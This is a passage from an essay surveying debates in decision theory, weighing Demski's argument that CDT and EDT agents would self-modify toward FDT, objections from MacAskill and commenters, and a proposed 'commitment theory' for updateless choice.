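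Another commenter finds it tendentious to define decision theory as a theory of rational acts. Neither the author nor FDT's defenders can win the argument just by choosing a definition. FDT's defenders need to show that beneficial dispositions can't lead to irrational acts. The high average utility of FDT agents doesn't show this, because people who distinguish beneficial dispositions from rational acts already accept that FDT agents have a high average.

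### Would agents keep their own theory?

Demski tries to provide such an argument in the comments on MacAskill's post. He grants that CDT and EDT are each optimal by their own standards. But he says that if CDT or EDT agents could choose a procedure for later use, they would choose FDT for many of the problems in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, whereas FDT agents would keep FDT. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) similarly claimed that EDT and CDT agents would choose to imitate a forerunner of FDT on a large class of problems.

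Wells uses the same kind of test against EDT. With his figures for Newcomb Coin Toss, Eva would pay up to $2,000 to become a CDT agent. She doesn't expect to become irrational, lose information or change her values, so he finds it anomalous that EDT wouldn't recommend itself.

A CDT agent wouldn't choose to follow FDT in every case, though. Suppose one predictor examined her yesterday and another will examine her tomorrow. Becoming a one-boxer would help her with tomorrow's predictor but cost her $1,000 with yesterday's. She would therefore prefer a procedure that one-boxes only when the predictor examines her after she adopts it.

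A commenter on the June 2026 post asks why a CDT agent could adopt FDT but not bind herself in some other way. If she can change how she will decide, she could make herself pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker without adopting FDT for anything else. This is a good objection to the claim that CDT agents need FDT in particular, but it doesn't explain why they must change themselves when FDT agents don't.

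Action-level FDT also fails Demski's test. Suppose an action-level FDT agent learns that someone is about to make the two copies in Dai's problem, and she can first become a UDT 1.1 agent. If she doesn't switch, both copies will choose A and get nothing, whereas switching will get them $10 each. By her own formula, she should switch, since that output leads to the better outcome. The same can happen in the guard-inmate dilemma if the reward for defecting is high enough. Updateful FDT agents fail the test too, since before a counterfactual mugging they would pay up to $4,950 to become agents who pay.

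Policy-level FDT agents have no reason to switch in these cases, because they already make the same choices as UDT agents. Demski's reply therefore supports policy-level FDT but not the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares published.

A theory can endorse itself and still be wrong. An agent who follows alphabetical decision theory, which picks the option that comes first in alphabetical order, will keep the theory if her options are "keep" and "replace". Failing to endorse itself may not make a theory wrong either, because someone who accepts global CDT already expects the best decision procedure to differ from the criterion for right acts. Demski allows that FDT may not be the only theory that endorses itself, but he thinks CDT's and EDT's failure to do so counts against them.

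Demski also thinks MacAskill's distinctions clarify the conflict without resolving it. In his view, the best decision procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should take the best actions. He rejects the idea that UDT and EDT just answer different questions. But his argument from average performance won't persuade someone like MacAskill, who can deny that acts should be judged by average performance.

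His argument that good advice shouldn't set an agent's decisions against each other applies to Eva, who pays $2,000 at the first stage to stop herself from buying the box at the second. Demski considers measuring this kind of conflict by checking whether another procedure would be at least as good from the standpoint of every decision involved, and better from at least one. The argument gives a reason to want acts and policies to agree, though MacAskill could still say that the best agent sometimes has to act wrongly.

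### Commitment theory

In July 2026, a LessWrong writer proposed calling the study of updateless choice *commitment theory*. Decision theory would cover which choices are rational, and commitment theory when people should make their future selves choose irrationally. The writer recommends a "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. People who make this commitment will refuse to give in to blackmail and will pay the driver who rescues them, without having to believe they are changing the past.

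The dispute over what depends on what remains part of decision theory, while the choice between updateful and updateless procedures becomes part of commitment theory. The writer says that this division gives the same recommendations as FDT. A defender of CDT could then agree that someone who leaves $1,000 beside a full box made a wise commitment, but still call the act irrational.

This is close to MacAskill's proposal, but the writer thinks global CDT doesn't go far enough, because it fails in counterfactual mugging once people know the coin landed tails. The great commitment still requires them to pay, even if they had never considered the problem.

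The writer calls the great commitment tautologically good. For CDT agents, this holds at most for predictions made after they commit. If an accurate prediction was made earlier, committing to one-box can't affect it and only costs the agent $1,000. The writer replies that nobody has been predicting people closely enough for this to matter, which may be true but is a claim about the world, not a tautology. The proposal also doesn't settle which earlier beliefs people should use to judge a commitment, so it leaves UDT's problem of choosing a prior unsolved.

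The writer thinks this approach ultimately fails, because explaining why people should keep a commitment once keeping it makes them worse off brings back the metaphysical questions that the new name was supposed to avoid.
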